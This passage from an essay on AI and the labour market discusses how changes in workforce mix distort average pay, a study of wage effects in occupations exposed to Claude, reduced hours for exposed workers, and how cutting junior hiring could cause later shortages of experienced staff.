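As with the accounting clerks, average pay can mislead when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a team has six senior staff on $100,000 and four juniors on $60,000, an average of $84,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises about 7 percent to $90,000, though nobody has had a raise. Average pay in exposed occupations can therefore hold steady while prospects worsen for people trying to enter them.

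In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found lower pay but no job losses, the reverse of the payroll study. They work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, and they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, classing them by recorded use of Claude. They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. But they put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the figure seems to mean that pay was 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

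No employment effect appears because occupation totals obscure a fall among young workers. The pay result is more doubtful. Pay losses are largest among low-paid workers, at 10.7 percent for the bottom quarter of earners and 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners show no significant loss. But low-paid restaurant and warehouse workers, who use AI little, got unusually large raises after the pandemic, so low-paid office workers would seem by comparison to have lost pay to AI. Few service occupations use Claude heavily, so the 24.3 percent figure may also depend on a handful of jobs.

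Workers can also lose income without a cut in their hourly rate. Dominski and Lee found that a 10-point rise in exposure was associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job and a 0.93 percentage point fall in the share of people working full time. The new graduates in the Census Bureau's study earned less partly because they worked in different sectors. Together with the payroll data, this suggests that AI's early effect on earnings, if it has one, falls mainly on people who don't get the jobs they trained for.

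### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Design studios train experts by giving juniors routine work. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the same practice in offices generally, where newcomers used to learn by summarising meetings, cleaning data and drafting memos. Employers now ask beginners for experience that entry-level jobs no longer provide.

Job adverts show a modest version of this. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of adverts for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. If entry-level posts normally make up 20 percent of adverts, a fall of 3 to 8 percent would reduce their share to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

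Even a lasting cut of a fifth in junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage of experienced workers. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 experienced workers, and each year a thirtieth of them retire and are replaced by juniors who have trained for five years. The number of experienced workers stays the same for the first five years after the cut. After that, about 670 fewer people qualify each year, so 15 years after the cut the occupation is short of about 6,700 experienced workers, or 7 percent. The shortage could not be fixed quickly, because new recruits would still need five years to qualify.

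Whether anyone would notice the 7 percent depends on what AI can do by the 2040s. If it makes each experienced worker 10 percent more productive and demand stays the same, there is no shortage. If it can also do experienced workers' jobs, the firms that stopped training were right to stop, though the people they didn't hire still lose out. The damaging case is in between, where AI handles beginners' work for decades but companies still need people who can tell when it is wrong. Firms can't know which case they face when deciding whether to hire this year's graduates.

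Licensing partly protects electricians and plumbers from this problem, because it usually requires an apprenticeship, and an apprentice is useful on site from the first week. Accountancy firms and software companies have no such arrangement for most of their juniors. They could copy the trades by paying beginners less during training, but they would risk losing them to competitors, as design studios would.
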